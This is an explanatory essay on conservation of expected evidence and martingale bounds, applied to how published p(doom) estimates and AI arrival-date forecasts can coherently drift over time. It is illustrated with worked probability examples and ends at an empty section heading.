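# Conservation of Expected Evidence and Predictable Drift in AI Risk Estimates

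## Why should a forecaster's future beliefs average out to the present one?

Under conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability theory, the probability a person assigns to a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they might assign after seeing the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 40 percent may expect to be at either 70 or 10 percent by Friday. But they cannot coherently expect to be at 60 percent on average, because they should then already be at 60 percent today.

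The rule matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), which usually take one of two forms. A "p(doom)" is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe, though people differ on what counts as doom and by what date it would happen. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when a defined level of AI will arrive, though people often report only its median date. Published estimates of both kinds have changed since 2016. Whether those changes count against the forecasters depends on what the rule requires, which is less than many people suppose.

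### Credence, updating and the derivation

A credence is the strength of a person's belief, measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The rule applies to a person's credence, which may differ from the probability they state in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. The first is that credences should obey the laws of probability. The second, called conditionalization or updating by Bayes' rule, is that when new evidence comes in, a person should drop every possibility it excludes and scale up their credences in the rest proportionally until they sum to 1.

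A homeowner suspects a leaking pipe behind her bathroom wall. She thinks 30 out of 100 houses like hers have a leak, so her credence is 30 percent. She is about to borrow a moisture meter that would read "damp" in 24 of the 30 leaky houses and in 16 of the 70 sound ones. Since 24 of those 40 damp readings come from leaky houses, a damp reading should raise her credence to 60 percent. The other 60 houses read dry, and 6 of them leak, so a dry reading should lower it to 10 percent. Before she uses the meter, she expects to end at 60 percent with probability 0.4 and at 10 percent with probability 0.6. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.24 + 0.06, or 30 percent, which equals her present credence.

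This was no accident of the numbers. Let H be the claim and E the evidence. Either E turns up or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) is P(E) × P(H|E), where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The same goes for "not E", and so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E).

This is the law of total probability. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, P(H|E) is her future credence if she sees E, P(H|not E) is her future credence if she does not, and the right-hand side is the average of her possible future credences. With more than two possible results, the sum has more terms. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that contemplating data that might arrive adds no information, because the chances of those data were already part of the person's view. They add that if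 thinking about the data gives her a reason to change her mind, her original view was faulty or incomplete.

### The witch trial

The name comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) takes its main example from Friedrich Spee. Spee was a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 published an attack on how the courts reasoned. In his account, the courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. They likewise treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt.

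Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a woman is a witch, and would go to 80 percent on hearing that she had led a wicked life and 70 percent on hearing that she had led a good one. However likely he thinks each report is, the average of his future estimates lies between 70 and 80 percent, so it can't equal 50. Either he should have been above 70 percent before he heard anything, or one of the two reports should lower his estimate. Spee was well placed to notice this because he had seen many cases and so had heard every branch of the argument, while anyone who followed a single trial heard only one. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

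A forecaster estimating p(doom) makes the judge's mistake if they would raise the estimate when an AI system misbehaves in testing and also raise it when the system behaves well, on the grounds that it must be hiding something. They may still treat suspiciously perfect behavior as a reason to raise the estimate, provided that ordinary good behavior would lower it enough to make the expected change across all outcomes zero.

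### Many steps: the martingale property

Nothing in the derivation limits it to one piece of evidence. Suppose the homeowner plans a second check, and that her choice of check depends on the first result. After a damp reading she will have a plumber drill an inspection hole, which would take her from 60 percent to 90 or to 30, with equal chances. After a dry reading she will just wait for the water bill. That has one chance in five of taking her from 10 percent to 30, and four chances in five of taking her down to 5. Each second step averages out to the credence before it, and so the whole plan averages out to 30 percent:

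| First result | Second result | Chance of this route | Final credence | Chance × credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | Hole looks wet | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Damp | Hole looks dry | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Dry | High bill | 12% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Dry | Normal bill | 48% | 5% | 2.4% |
| **All routes** | | **100%** | | **30%** |

Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. If p(t) is the credence at time t, and E_t is an average taken with the information available at t, then E_t[p(t+1)] = p(t). Repeating the step gives E_t[p(t+k)] = p(t) for any number of steps k. The term comes from the theory of fair gambling. Metodiev and colleagues quote the probabilist Joseph Doob, who described learning as a fair game that a person plays with nature.

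In their example, an analyst gives equal credence to two hypotheses about a repeated trial. One is that it succeeds exactly half the time, and the other is that its success rate is unknown and could be any value. Five successes in a row raise the second hypothesis from 50 percent to about 84. The analyst now puts the chance of a sixth success at about 80 percent. A success would raise the hypothesis to about 90 percent, and a failure would lower it to about 60. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 84. A credence can therefore have risen several times in a row, and probably be about to rise again, while its expected change is zero. It also follows that successive changes are uncorrelated under the forecaster's own probabilities, because the last change doesn't help predict the average of the next.

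A person can't get round this by choosing when to stop looking. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, imagines a scientist with money for a dozen experiments who plans to stop as soon as the results confirm her pet theory. She fakes no data and updates honestly. A theorem of Doob's about stopping rules implies that her expected credence when she stops still equals her credence at the start. Her plan may make a favorable ending more likely, but this is offset by her lower credence in the sequences where confirmation never comes.

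### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that H means the same thing throughout, as "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" does. "AI will cause human extinction within fifty years" is a new claim every year, so its probability need not stay level on average.

The remaining conditions, which Briggs (2009) states in *Distorted Reflection*, concern the forecaster. She must be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever she then takes as evidence will be true. The possible pieces of evidence must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. She must also know her own credences. Forgetting breaks these conditions. In an example Briggs takes from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti tonight expects that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. Her future credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will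 be 10 percent, but she should not adopt that figure now, when she can see what she is eating.

Few people can be certain that they will reason perfectly, but the rule is still useful to those who can't. Briggs shows that someone who expects to come close to ideal updating should come close to obeying the rule.

### The reflection principle and the sure loss

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm that makes the trust in one's future self explicit. Where Cr₀ is a person's credence now and Cr₁ her credence at some later time, the reflection principle is

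Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Under this principle, a forecaster's current credence in A, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in A, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives back the conservation rule. Spohn (2023) points to nearly equivalent principles that predate van Fraassen's, in his own work of 1978 and in a 1983 paper by Michael Goldstein.

Van Fraassen defends the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose a person's credence in a claim sets the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If she is at 50 percent today and certain to be at 75 percent tomorrow, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today for 50 cents and sell it back to her tomorrow for 75. She loses 25 cents whether or not the claim is true.

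When she can foresee only the average change, that simple trade no longer guarantees a profit, because her price might fall. The bookmaker needs a cleverer plan, such as the one Zollman and Dorst (2024) give in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*. Suppose a fair coin is about to land. If it lands heads, the bettor will learn this and become 100 percent confident in heads. If it lands tails, she will not register the result and will stay at 50 percent. Her expected credence tomorrow is therefore 75 percent, though her credence today is 50 percent. Today the bookmaker buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Tomorrow, if her price for that ticket has risen to $1, he does nothing. If it is still 50 cents, he sells her two heads tickets at that price.

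If the coin lands heads, she has taken in 50 cents and must pay out a dollar. If it lands tails, she has taken in 50 cents and spent a dollar on two worthless tickets. She loses 50 cents either way, even though the bookmaker knew nothing about the coin that she could not have worked out herself. Her mistake is that she knows today that she will still be at 50 percent tomorrow only if the coin has landed tails, yet she would still buy tickets on heads when that happens.

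Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they disagree about how much one proves when the bets are made at different times. Part of the worry, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), is that these arguments seem to overgeneralize. The spaghetti eater can be made to lose money too, though her present credence is sensible. Briggs replies that her losses are a sign of self-doubt, since she suspects her future opinions of being faulty, and that such a suspicion can be both reasonable and consistent. Zollman and Dorst add that if the bettor stays at 50 percent only because she does not know her own credences, she could notice the price she is about to post, infer that the coin landed tails, and correct herself before she loses anything.

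These objections narrow the betting argument but don't affect the derivation. If a forecaster expects to learn properly but still expects her estimate to be higher on average next year, her estimate today is mistaken. If she expects her future judgment to be impaired, she has less reason to defer to it.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can obey the rule and still be far from right. One forecaster can have a p(doom) of 2 percent and another a p(doom) of 90 percent, and both can satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some coherent priors never allow a person to generalize from experience, so she could see a hundred black ravens without becoming more confident that the next will be black. Someone who ignores all evidence also passes the test, since her future credence will always equal her present one. Zollman and Dorst consider a bettor who decides to ignore the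 coin in order to satisfy the reflection principle. They judge this worse than her original fault, because she throws away information to satisfy a principle that she was supposed to satisfy by using information well.

Coherence should also be kept separate from accuracy because the average in the rule uses the forecaster's own probabilities, and someone who knows more will compute a different average. Suppose the homeowner at 30 percent has a plumber who already knows that the pipe leaks. In leaky houses the meter reads damp 80 percent of the time, so he calculates her expected credence after the reading as 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50 percent. He can predict a 20-point rise that she can't, even though she has made no mistake. Anyone who looks back at an old forecast also knows more than the forecaster did, so a drift that seems obvious in hindsight does not by itself show that the forecaster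 was incoherent.

### Which numbers have to stay level

The rule applies to expected values as well as to probabilities of fixed claims. If a forecaster is sure that some defined kind of AI will eventually arrive, and her mean date for its arrival is 2040, then the average of the mean dates she may hold next year must also be 2040. The same need not be true of her median date.

A coherent forecaster's probability should stay level on average, but her odds and log-odds need not. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Many forecasters prefer log-odds because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Consider someone at 30 percent who is equally likely to move to 50 percent or to 10 percent. Her probability is level on average. The corresponding odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. Averaging their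 logarithms gives the logarithm of 1 to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 25 percent, so her log-odds fall on average. Averaging the odds gives 5 to 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 36 percent, so her odds rise on average. A test for drift in published forecasts therefore has to use probabilities, since a coherent forecaster can appear to drift down in log-odds and up in odds.

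## Can a coherent forecaster expect to move mostly one way?

A coherent forecaster can be almost sure that her credence is about to rise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99 percent confident that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. Her credence has a 99 percent chance of rising one point, to 100 percent, and a 1 percent chance of falling 99 points, to zero, so the expected change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. She can't move to 100 percent before she reads the paper, because she would then be certain of something that turns out false one time in a hundred.

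A skewed update is a likely small move one way balanced by an unlikely large move the other way. Conservation of expected evidence fixes the average of a person's future credences, but not the likely direction of change. Yudkowsky wrote in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a strong chance of weak evidence on one side must go with a weak chance of strong evidence on the other. A simpler but false version of the rule also circulated. An old wiki entry of the same name on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, advised anyone who could anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now. An editor later added a sentence to the entry explaining that the size of a change matters as well as its direction.

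### The "random epistemic walk"

Yudkowsky himself later wrote a Facebook post that sounds like the false version. He described watching other people update slowly toward views he had reached six years earlier, and contrasted this with a life spent on "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered whether Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' forecasts, would do better if it tried to predict what its own forecast would be in three years.

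The writer Scott Alexander had a similar worry about a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. In a passage quoted in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, he compared it to a stock that falls for twenty days in a row. He thought someone should notice the pattern by about the tenth day and bet against the stock, which would halt the decline.

In 2022 Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, answered both of them. In a symmetric random walk, every step is as likely to go up as down, and by the same amount. A martingale only needs steps that average out to zero. Lewis takes the French presidential election of 2022, when a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of winning. The next piece of news would take her to 63 percent if it favored Macron and to 54 percent if it did not. Lewis leaves out the odds of each, but the rule determines them.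 If q is the chance of favorable news, then

63q + 54(1 − q) = 60,

which gives q = 2/3. She is twice as likely to go up as down, and falls twice as far when she does fall. If the odds stayed the same at each step, she would rise four times in a row about 20 percent of the time, against 6 percent for someone whose direction depended on a fair coin. An onlooker who saw those four rises might accuse her of being slow, though she had made no error.

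Stock prices can behave this way too, as one commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* pointed out. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a buyer offers $200 a share. The price might jump to $170 and then rise slowly towards $200, unless the deal collapses and the price falls back to about $100. Ignoring interest, a price of $170 corresponds to a 70 percent chance of the deal closing, since 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. A trader who notices the rise and buys at $170 will probably make $30 but has a 30 percent chance of losing $70, so on average makes nothing.

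Yudkowsky was right if by a random walk he meant a path with no foreseeable average change, which is a martingale, but he was wrong if he meant a path whose direction nobody could guess, as Lewis's example shows. He may have had only the Metaculus forecasts of AI's arrival in mind. The question would then be whether those forecasts moved too slowly, which the general rule can't settle.

Lewis concludes that a steady drift is an unreliable sign of irrationality, and this seems right. A drift should still raise some suspicion, because people who react too slowly to news will produce long runs in one direction, probably more often than coherent forecasters do. How much suspicion it should raise depends on how often a coherent forecaster would produce the same run on the same question. On a question with a deadline, for instance, a coherent forecaster's estimate will often drift downward because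 time is passing.

### A frightening model and a river

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to p(doom). Writing in 2023, he imagined a forecaster who was 80 percent confident that GPT-6, then a future model from the company OpenAI, would be "scary smart". If it was, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it wasn't, at 10 percent. Her present p(doom) should therefore be

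0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent.

Her estimate has an 80 percent chance of rising by 8 points and a 20 percent chance of falling by 32. She can correctly say beforehand that it will probably rise, and this doesn't mean her current estimate of 42 percent is wrong.

The forecaster in this example becomes more worried because she has learned something alarming. In a stranger example, which the researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith, a woman in a boat is 80 percent confident that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, a sign one mile downstream will say so. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. After a mile, there is a 20 percent chance that she will see the sign and her estimate will drop to zero, and an 80 percent chance that she will see no sign and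 it will rise to 10 percent. So she will probably become more worried about an event that she is 92 percent sure will not happen.

### How much of a rise can one expect?

The woman on the river can expect her credence to rise, but only a little. The limit follows from the fact that a credence is never negative. Let p be her present credence and Q her credence at some later date. Suppose she wants to know the chance that Q will be at least k times p. Those cases contribute at least kp × P(Q ≥ kp) to the average of Q, and all the other cases contribute at least zero. Since the average of Q is p,

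p ≥ kp × P(Q ≥ kp), and so P(Q ≥ kp) ≤ 1/k.

Markov's inequality implies that a coherent forecaster can't give more than a 50 percent chance to her credence doubling by next January, or more than a 10 percent chance to it growing tenfold.

Markov's inequality covers only a single date, and her credence might double in March and fall back by January. The same limit holds for the chance that it *ever* doubles. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), this result goes back to Jean Ville's work of 1939. To prove it, suppose she stops following the evidence when her credence first reaches kp, or on some fixed date if it hasn't reached kp by then. Doob's theorem about stopping rules, discussed earlier, implies that her average credence when she stops is still p. The argument for Markov's inequality then applies as before, and since it works for any fixed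 date, however distant, the limit holds for all time. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the gambling version, which is that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%.

The true chance is sometimes equal to 1/k and sometimes below it. De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the gap exactly. For a martingale it has two sources: the credence may jump past the target instead of landing on it, and some credence may remain on the paths that have not reached the target. Neither happens in the river example. The limit on the chance of rising from 8 percent to 10 is 8/10, or 80 percent, and this is exactly her chance of doing so, because otherwise her credence drops to zero. In the GPT-6 example, the limit on the chance of rising from 42 percent to 50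 is 84 percent, and the chance of doing so when the model appears is 80 percent. The missing 4 points come from the case where the model is disappointing and her credence falls to 10 percent. That case has a 20 percent chance, and from there she has at most a 20 percent chance of later climbing to 50, which makes 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

The more credence a forecaster would keep if her estimate didn't rise, the less likely a rise must be, so ruling out a large fall also limits the chance of a large rise. De la Peña and colleagues show that if a fair process can never drop below half its starting value, its chance of ever doubling is at most one in three. If a forecaster with a p(doom) of 10 percent is certain that nothing she learns in the next decade will take her below 5 percent, she can give herself at most a one-in-three chance of reaching 20 percent in that decade.

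The limits are most demanding for people who begin with very low numbers:

| Present credence | Greatest chance of ever reaching 1% | Greatest chance of ever reaching 10% | Greatest chance of ever reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | already there | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| 5% | already there | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

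A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent can think it quite possible that her estimate will one day rise to 2 or 3 percent. But a sceptic who puts it at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, must be at least 99.99 percent sure that her estimate will never reach 0.2 percent. Even at 0.2 percent she would be only slightly worried, and most people would still say she thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

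Carlsmith thinks that many sceptics aren't this confident that they will stay calm. A person's earlier credences also limit how far a particular piece of evidence E can raise her credence in a hypothesis H. Because P(H and E) can't exceed P(H), P(H|E) can't exceed P(H)/P(E), so evidence she thinks 50 percent likely can at most double her credence. Suppose the sceptic at 0.00002 percent had thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be at least as impressive as it turned out to be. Seeing this could not by itself take her above 0.00004 percent. If it takes her to 1 percent, her earlier credences were incoherent.

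Another of Carlsmith's sceptics keeps her p(doom) below one in a thousand because the argument for doom has not appeared in a leading scientific journal. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will appear in one within five years, and that this would raise her p(doom) above 1 percent. That possibility alone contributes more than 0.1 × 1 percent, or one in a thousand, to her current p(doom). She can't coherently be below one in a thousand now unless she thinks publication is less likely or would persuade her less.

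The same limits apply to the credence in survival of someone nearly certain of doom. If her p(doom) is 99.99 percent, she gives survival a 0.01 percent chance. Dropping to a p(doom) of 99 percent would raise that chance a hundredfold, so she must think it at most 1 percent likely that her p(doom) will ever fall that low. If her p(doom) is 90 percent, she can give up to a 20 percent chance that it will ever fall to 50 percent.

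A move further in the direction a forecaster already leans can be much more likely. If her estimate is 1 percent, the chance that it ever falls to 0.1 percent can be as high as 99/99.9, or about 99 percent. A sceptic can therefore be nearly sure that she will become more sceptical, but not that she will become worried.

### Swinging back and forth

Some people report that their p(doom) goes up and down with the day of the week. A coherent forecaster can expect some of this, but not much. If she starts at 20 percent, the chance that she ever reaches 30 is at most 20/30, or 2/3. To return to 20, her credence that the catastrophe won't happen has to rise from 70 percent to 80, which has a chance of at most 70/80, or 7/8. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) contains a version of Ville's inequality that holds from any moment onward, given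 everything known by then, so the two limits can be multiplied. The chance of one full swing up and back is therefore at most 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, or 58 percent, and the chance of ten is at most (7/12)¹⁰, which is less than half a percent. Overshooting 30 percent doesn't raise these limits, since a forecaster who jumps to 35 is less likely to get back to 20.

Adding up the limits for every possible number of swings shows that a coherent forecaster will move between 20 and 30 percent at most three times on average over her whole life, counting each direction separately. Someone who expects to do so several times a month is not reporting coherent credences, and her estimates may instead reflect her moods.

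Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove a more general result. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100 percent. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so she can't expect to keep changing her mind by large amounts and remain as unsure as she was. If she starts at 20 percent, her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each five-point change adds 0.05² = 0.0025 of movement, so she can expect at most 64 such changes before the question is settled.

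### Does evidence usually move people towards the truth?

Lewis also claims that a person's current credence determines the likely direction of her future updates. If she thinks Macron will probably win, she should think the next piece of news will probably favor him. Carlsmith says something similar about many cases, though not all. If this is right, an AI sceptic should expect to grow calmer over the years, and growing steadily more worried would be a bad sign for her original view.

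There is a true claim nearby. If H is true, then the average of a person's later credences in H is at least as high as her present credence. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove this and report that none of the many economists and statisticians they asked had known it. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give a shorter proof. By Bayes' rule, evidence that takes a person from p to q must be q/p times as probable if H is true as she now thinks it is. Higher values of q therefore get more weight when H is true, and

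E[Q | H] = E[Q²]/p = p + Var(Q)/p,

where Var(Q), the variance, is the average squared distance of Q from p. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when the evidence can't change her mind. For the homeowner with the damp wall, who was at 30 percent and could go to 60 or to 10, the variance is 0.06, and 0.06/0.3 gives the 20-point rise that her plumber could foresee.

This result is about averages, so it doesn't imply that a person will probably move toward the truth. In an example from Francetich and Kreps, Alice has a die that she thinks is 10 percent likely to be loaded. A loaded die comes up five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. Suppose the die is loaded and she throws it once. Four times out of five she gets another number, which lowers her credence that it is loaded to about 9.6 percent. One time in five she gets a five, which raises it to about 11.8 percent. On average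 her credence rises slightly, to 10.06 percent, but she has an 80 percent chance of moving away from the truth.

Someone who knows *how* H is true can also expect another person's credence in H to fall on average. Hart and Rinott describe three equally likely states, in two of which H is true, so a person's initial credence in H is 2/3. A signal is likely in the first H state, fairly unlikely in the state where H is false, and in between in the second H state. If the second H state is the real one, her expected credence in H after looking for the signal is about 65.7 percent, slightly lower than before. The evidence favors H on average across all the ways H might be true, but some of those ways produce evidence more like what she would see if H were false. An AI catastrophe that gave reassuring signs until shortly before it happened would be an example.

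A forecaster doesn't know whether H is true, so she can't use these averages to predict which way she will go. But she can predict, by the theorem in *the principle of predicted improvement*, that she will on average give more credence to whichever answer is right. The woman on the river gives 8 percent to dying and 92 percent to surviving, so her expected credence in the true outcome is now 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or 85.3 percent. She expects it to be 85.6 percent after a mile. The improvement comes entirely from the chance of seeing the sign. Even if she is going to survive, there is a 78 percent chance that she will see no sign and become more worried. But the other 22 percent of the time her credence in dying drops to zero, which brings its average, given that she survives, down from 8 percent to 7.8.

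The river is therefore a counterexample to the claim about direction, and there are others. A small step need not be biased toward the likelier answer. Lewis argues that it should have a bias similar to that of learning the answer outright, which would move someone at 60 percent up 60 percent of the time. The discussion of *the principle of predicted improvement* contains a simple model in which a credence moves one point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100. Because the steps are equal in size, each must be as likely to go up as down, even at 60 percent, where the forecaster has a 60 percent chance of finishing at 100. Even someone who knew that the forecaster would finish at 100 would give her next step from 60 only a 50.8 percent chance of going up. Lewis says that symmetric random walks arise mainly when a forecaster is near 50 percent, but this one is symmetric at every credence between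 0 and 100.

Lewis is right when the evidence nearly settles the question, as the newspaper does. He is also right, but only barely, when the evidence is weak and equally reliable whichever answer is true. Suppose a poll points to the eventual winner 55 percent of the time. A forecaster who gives Macron a 60 percent chance should expect the poll to favor him with probability 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 51 percent. In Lewis's own example, the chance of favorable news was 67 percent, but Macron's being the favorite added very little to it. Under the example's assumptions, favorable news would appear 70 percent of the time if Macron was going to win and about 62 percent of the time if he was going to lose, so it was the more common kind of news either way. A forecaster therefore needs to know what kind of evidence is coming, as well as what she now believes, to tell which way she will probably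 move.

Carlsmith thinks that an AI sceptic who finds herself becoming more worried may be in a position like the one on the river. She may think that highly capable AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it will probably be safe, and that little evidence about its safety will come before the AI itself does. As the years pass with no sign that progress has stalled, her p(doom) should rise, and it should fall later if the AI proves safe. But if early systems give her good evidence about how dangerous the later ones will be, her p(doom) may start to fall well before they arrive. The rise she can expect is also small. A sceptic who started at 8 percent should have given herself at most a 16 percent chance of ever reaching 50 percent.

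## How should the number change just because time passes?

Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day and asks whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance at the start is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the first roll isn't a zero, nine rolls remain and the chance is 61 percent. If no zero appears, the estimate keeps falling, to 41 percent after five rolls, 10 percent after nine and 0 percent after the tenth. It falls because fewer rolls remain, even though nobody has learned anything about the die.

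The expected change is still zero every day. Before the first roll, the estimate has a 10 percent chance of rising 35 points, to 100, and a 90 percent chance of falling 3.9 points. If no zero comes up in the ten rolls, which has a 35 percent chance of happening, an onlooker sees ten falls in a row, much like the ones that bothered Scott Alexander. Lewis compares this to a financial option losing value as its expiry date approaches, and notes that forecasters commonly lower such estimates "for the passage of time".

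Advanced AI is like the zero in that it might arrive in any year. But forecasters ask about its arrival in several ways, and time passing affects the answers differently.

### Three questions about one event

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The die's is 10 percent a day. For an event that can happen at any moment, let h be the hazard rate per year, and suppose it is constant. If we cut each year into n short intervals, the chance of the event in any one of them is about h/n. The chance of getting through s years without it is then (1 − h/n)^(ns), which approaches e^(−hs) as n grows. If it is now year t and the event hasn't happened:

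- The chance that it happens by year T is 1 − e^(−h(T − t)). This is a fixed-date question, and the answer falls to zero as t approaches T.
- The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − e^(−10h). This is a rolling-horizon question. Since t doesn't appear in the formula, the answer stays level.
- The median arrival date is t + (ln 2)/h, where ln 2 is about 0.69. It moves one year later every year.

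Take a forecaster in 2026 who is sure that the hazard rate for some kind of AI is about 3.5 percent a year, which makes the median wait twenty years. If the AI doesn't arrive, her answers will be:

| Year | Arrival by 2046 | Arrival within ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 29% | 2046 |
| 2031 | 41% | 29% | 2051 |
| 2036 | 29% | 29% | 2056 |
| 2041 | 16% | 29% | 2061 |
| 2046 | 0% | 29% | 2066 |

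Her view of AI doesn't change. A journalist who followed only the 2046 question would report that she had lost faith in the technology, and one who followed only her median would report that she kept pushing back her forecast.

A person can coherently say every year that something is twenty years away if the hazard rate is constant and she knows it. She has a 50 percent chance of still saying it after twenty years, and a 12.5 percent chance after sixty. But few people know the rate. For someone who is unsure of it, each year without the event is evidence that the rate is low, so her median date should move back by more than a year per year.

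If AI systems improve every year, the hazard rate may well be rising. Suppose it starts at zero in 2026 and rises in a straight line, again with a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2046. After ten years without an arrival, the forecaster's probability of arrival by 2046 will have fallen from 50 percent to 41 percent, while her probability of arrival within the next ten years will have risen from 16 percent to 41 percent. Her median will have moved only from 2046 to 2048, so it will be twelve years away instead of twenty. If she still says "twenty years" in 2036, she needs other evidence that AI will arrive later than she expected.

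Waiting alone can never make a median date earlier, however the hazard rate changes over time. Learning that the event hasn't happened yet removes the earliest dates from the distribution and doesn't change the relative chances of the others.

### Why a median date may drift

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to AI arriving in 2030 and a 40 percent chance to 2060. Her median is 2030. If she then learns the true date, her median will be 2030 with probability 0.6 and 2060 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is

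0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2060 = 2042.

She can foresee, without having made a mistake, that her median will move later by an average of twelve years. Her mean date is already 2042, so she doesn't expect it to move. A median date is therefore not a martingale, unlike a mean date.

The constant hazard rate gives the size of the drift exactly. Over a short time d, the event has a chance hd of happening, which would bring the median forward by (ln 2)/h. Otherwise the median recedes by d. The average change is

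d − hd × (ln 2)/h = d(1 − ln 2),

or about 0.31 years later for each year that passes. The mean date is t + 1/h, and the same sum for it gives d − hd × 1/h = 0.

A forecaster can expect their median date for AI's arrival to move later on average. The true date is as likely to be earlier than the median as later, but it can't be before today and might be a century away, so a median that is too early can be wrong by much more than one that is too late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives August 2026 forecasts for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by January 2030 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070.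 If it arrives before his median date, his median will have moved earlier by at most about 3.4 years. That has a 50 percent chance of happening, so it makes the average change at most 1.7 years earlier. If it arrives after October 2070, which has a 10 percent chance, his median will have moved later by more than 40 years, and this makes the average change at least four years later. Lifland should therefore expect his median to have moved later by more than two years on average by the time the answer is known.

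If a forecaster thinks AI may never arrive, she has no finite mean date, and the average move is later still.

This holds for the whole course of learning, but a single step can go the other way. Suppose a forecaster gives 46 percent to 2030, 10 percent to 2040 and 44 percent to 2100, so her median is 2040. She is about to learn only whether 2040 is the right date. There is a 90 percent chance that it isn't, in which case her median becomes 2030. On average, this step moves her median nine years earlier. But her mean date is about 2062, so the later steps must, on average, move her median back past 2040.

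For lopsided distributions like these, Lewis's rule of thumb is that he expects the mean of his distribution usually to move towards its most likely value, with a small chance of a large move the other way. The rule fits the forecaster with a mean date of 2042, who has a 60 percent chance of moving to 2030. It fails when the only news is that nothing has happened. With a constant hazard rate, the most likely moment is always now, but the mean date will probably move later.

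Forecasters whose distributions have a long right tail should therefore be less surprised when their median moves later over the years than when it moves earlier. The gap between median and mean can't explain the earlier dates that many forecasters now give. A coherent forecaster can still move to earlier dates if she learns that AI is progressing faster than she expected, or if a small shift earlier was likely all along and was balanced by a small chance of a large shift later.

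Some of the movement in published charts of AI timelines is due only to time passing. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2020 Metaculus forecasters put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, 50 years away. By February 2026 their median was 2033, or seven years away. The wait had shrunk by 43 years, six of which had passed since 2020, while the forecast date had moved 37 years earlier. The review's text calls the estimate a median but its chart caption calls it a mean, which matters because only a mean date should stay level on average.

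### What is a p(doom) a probability of?

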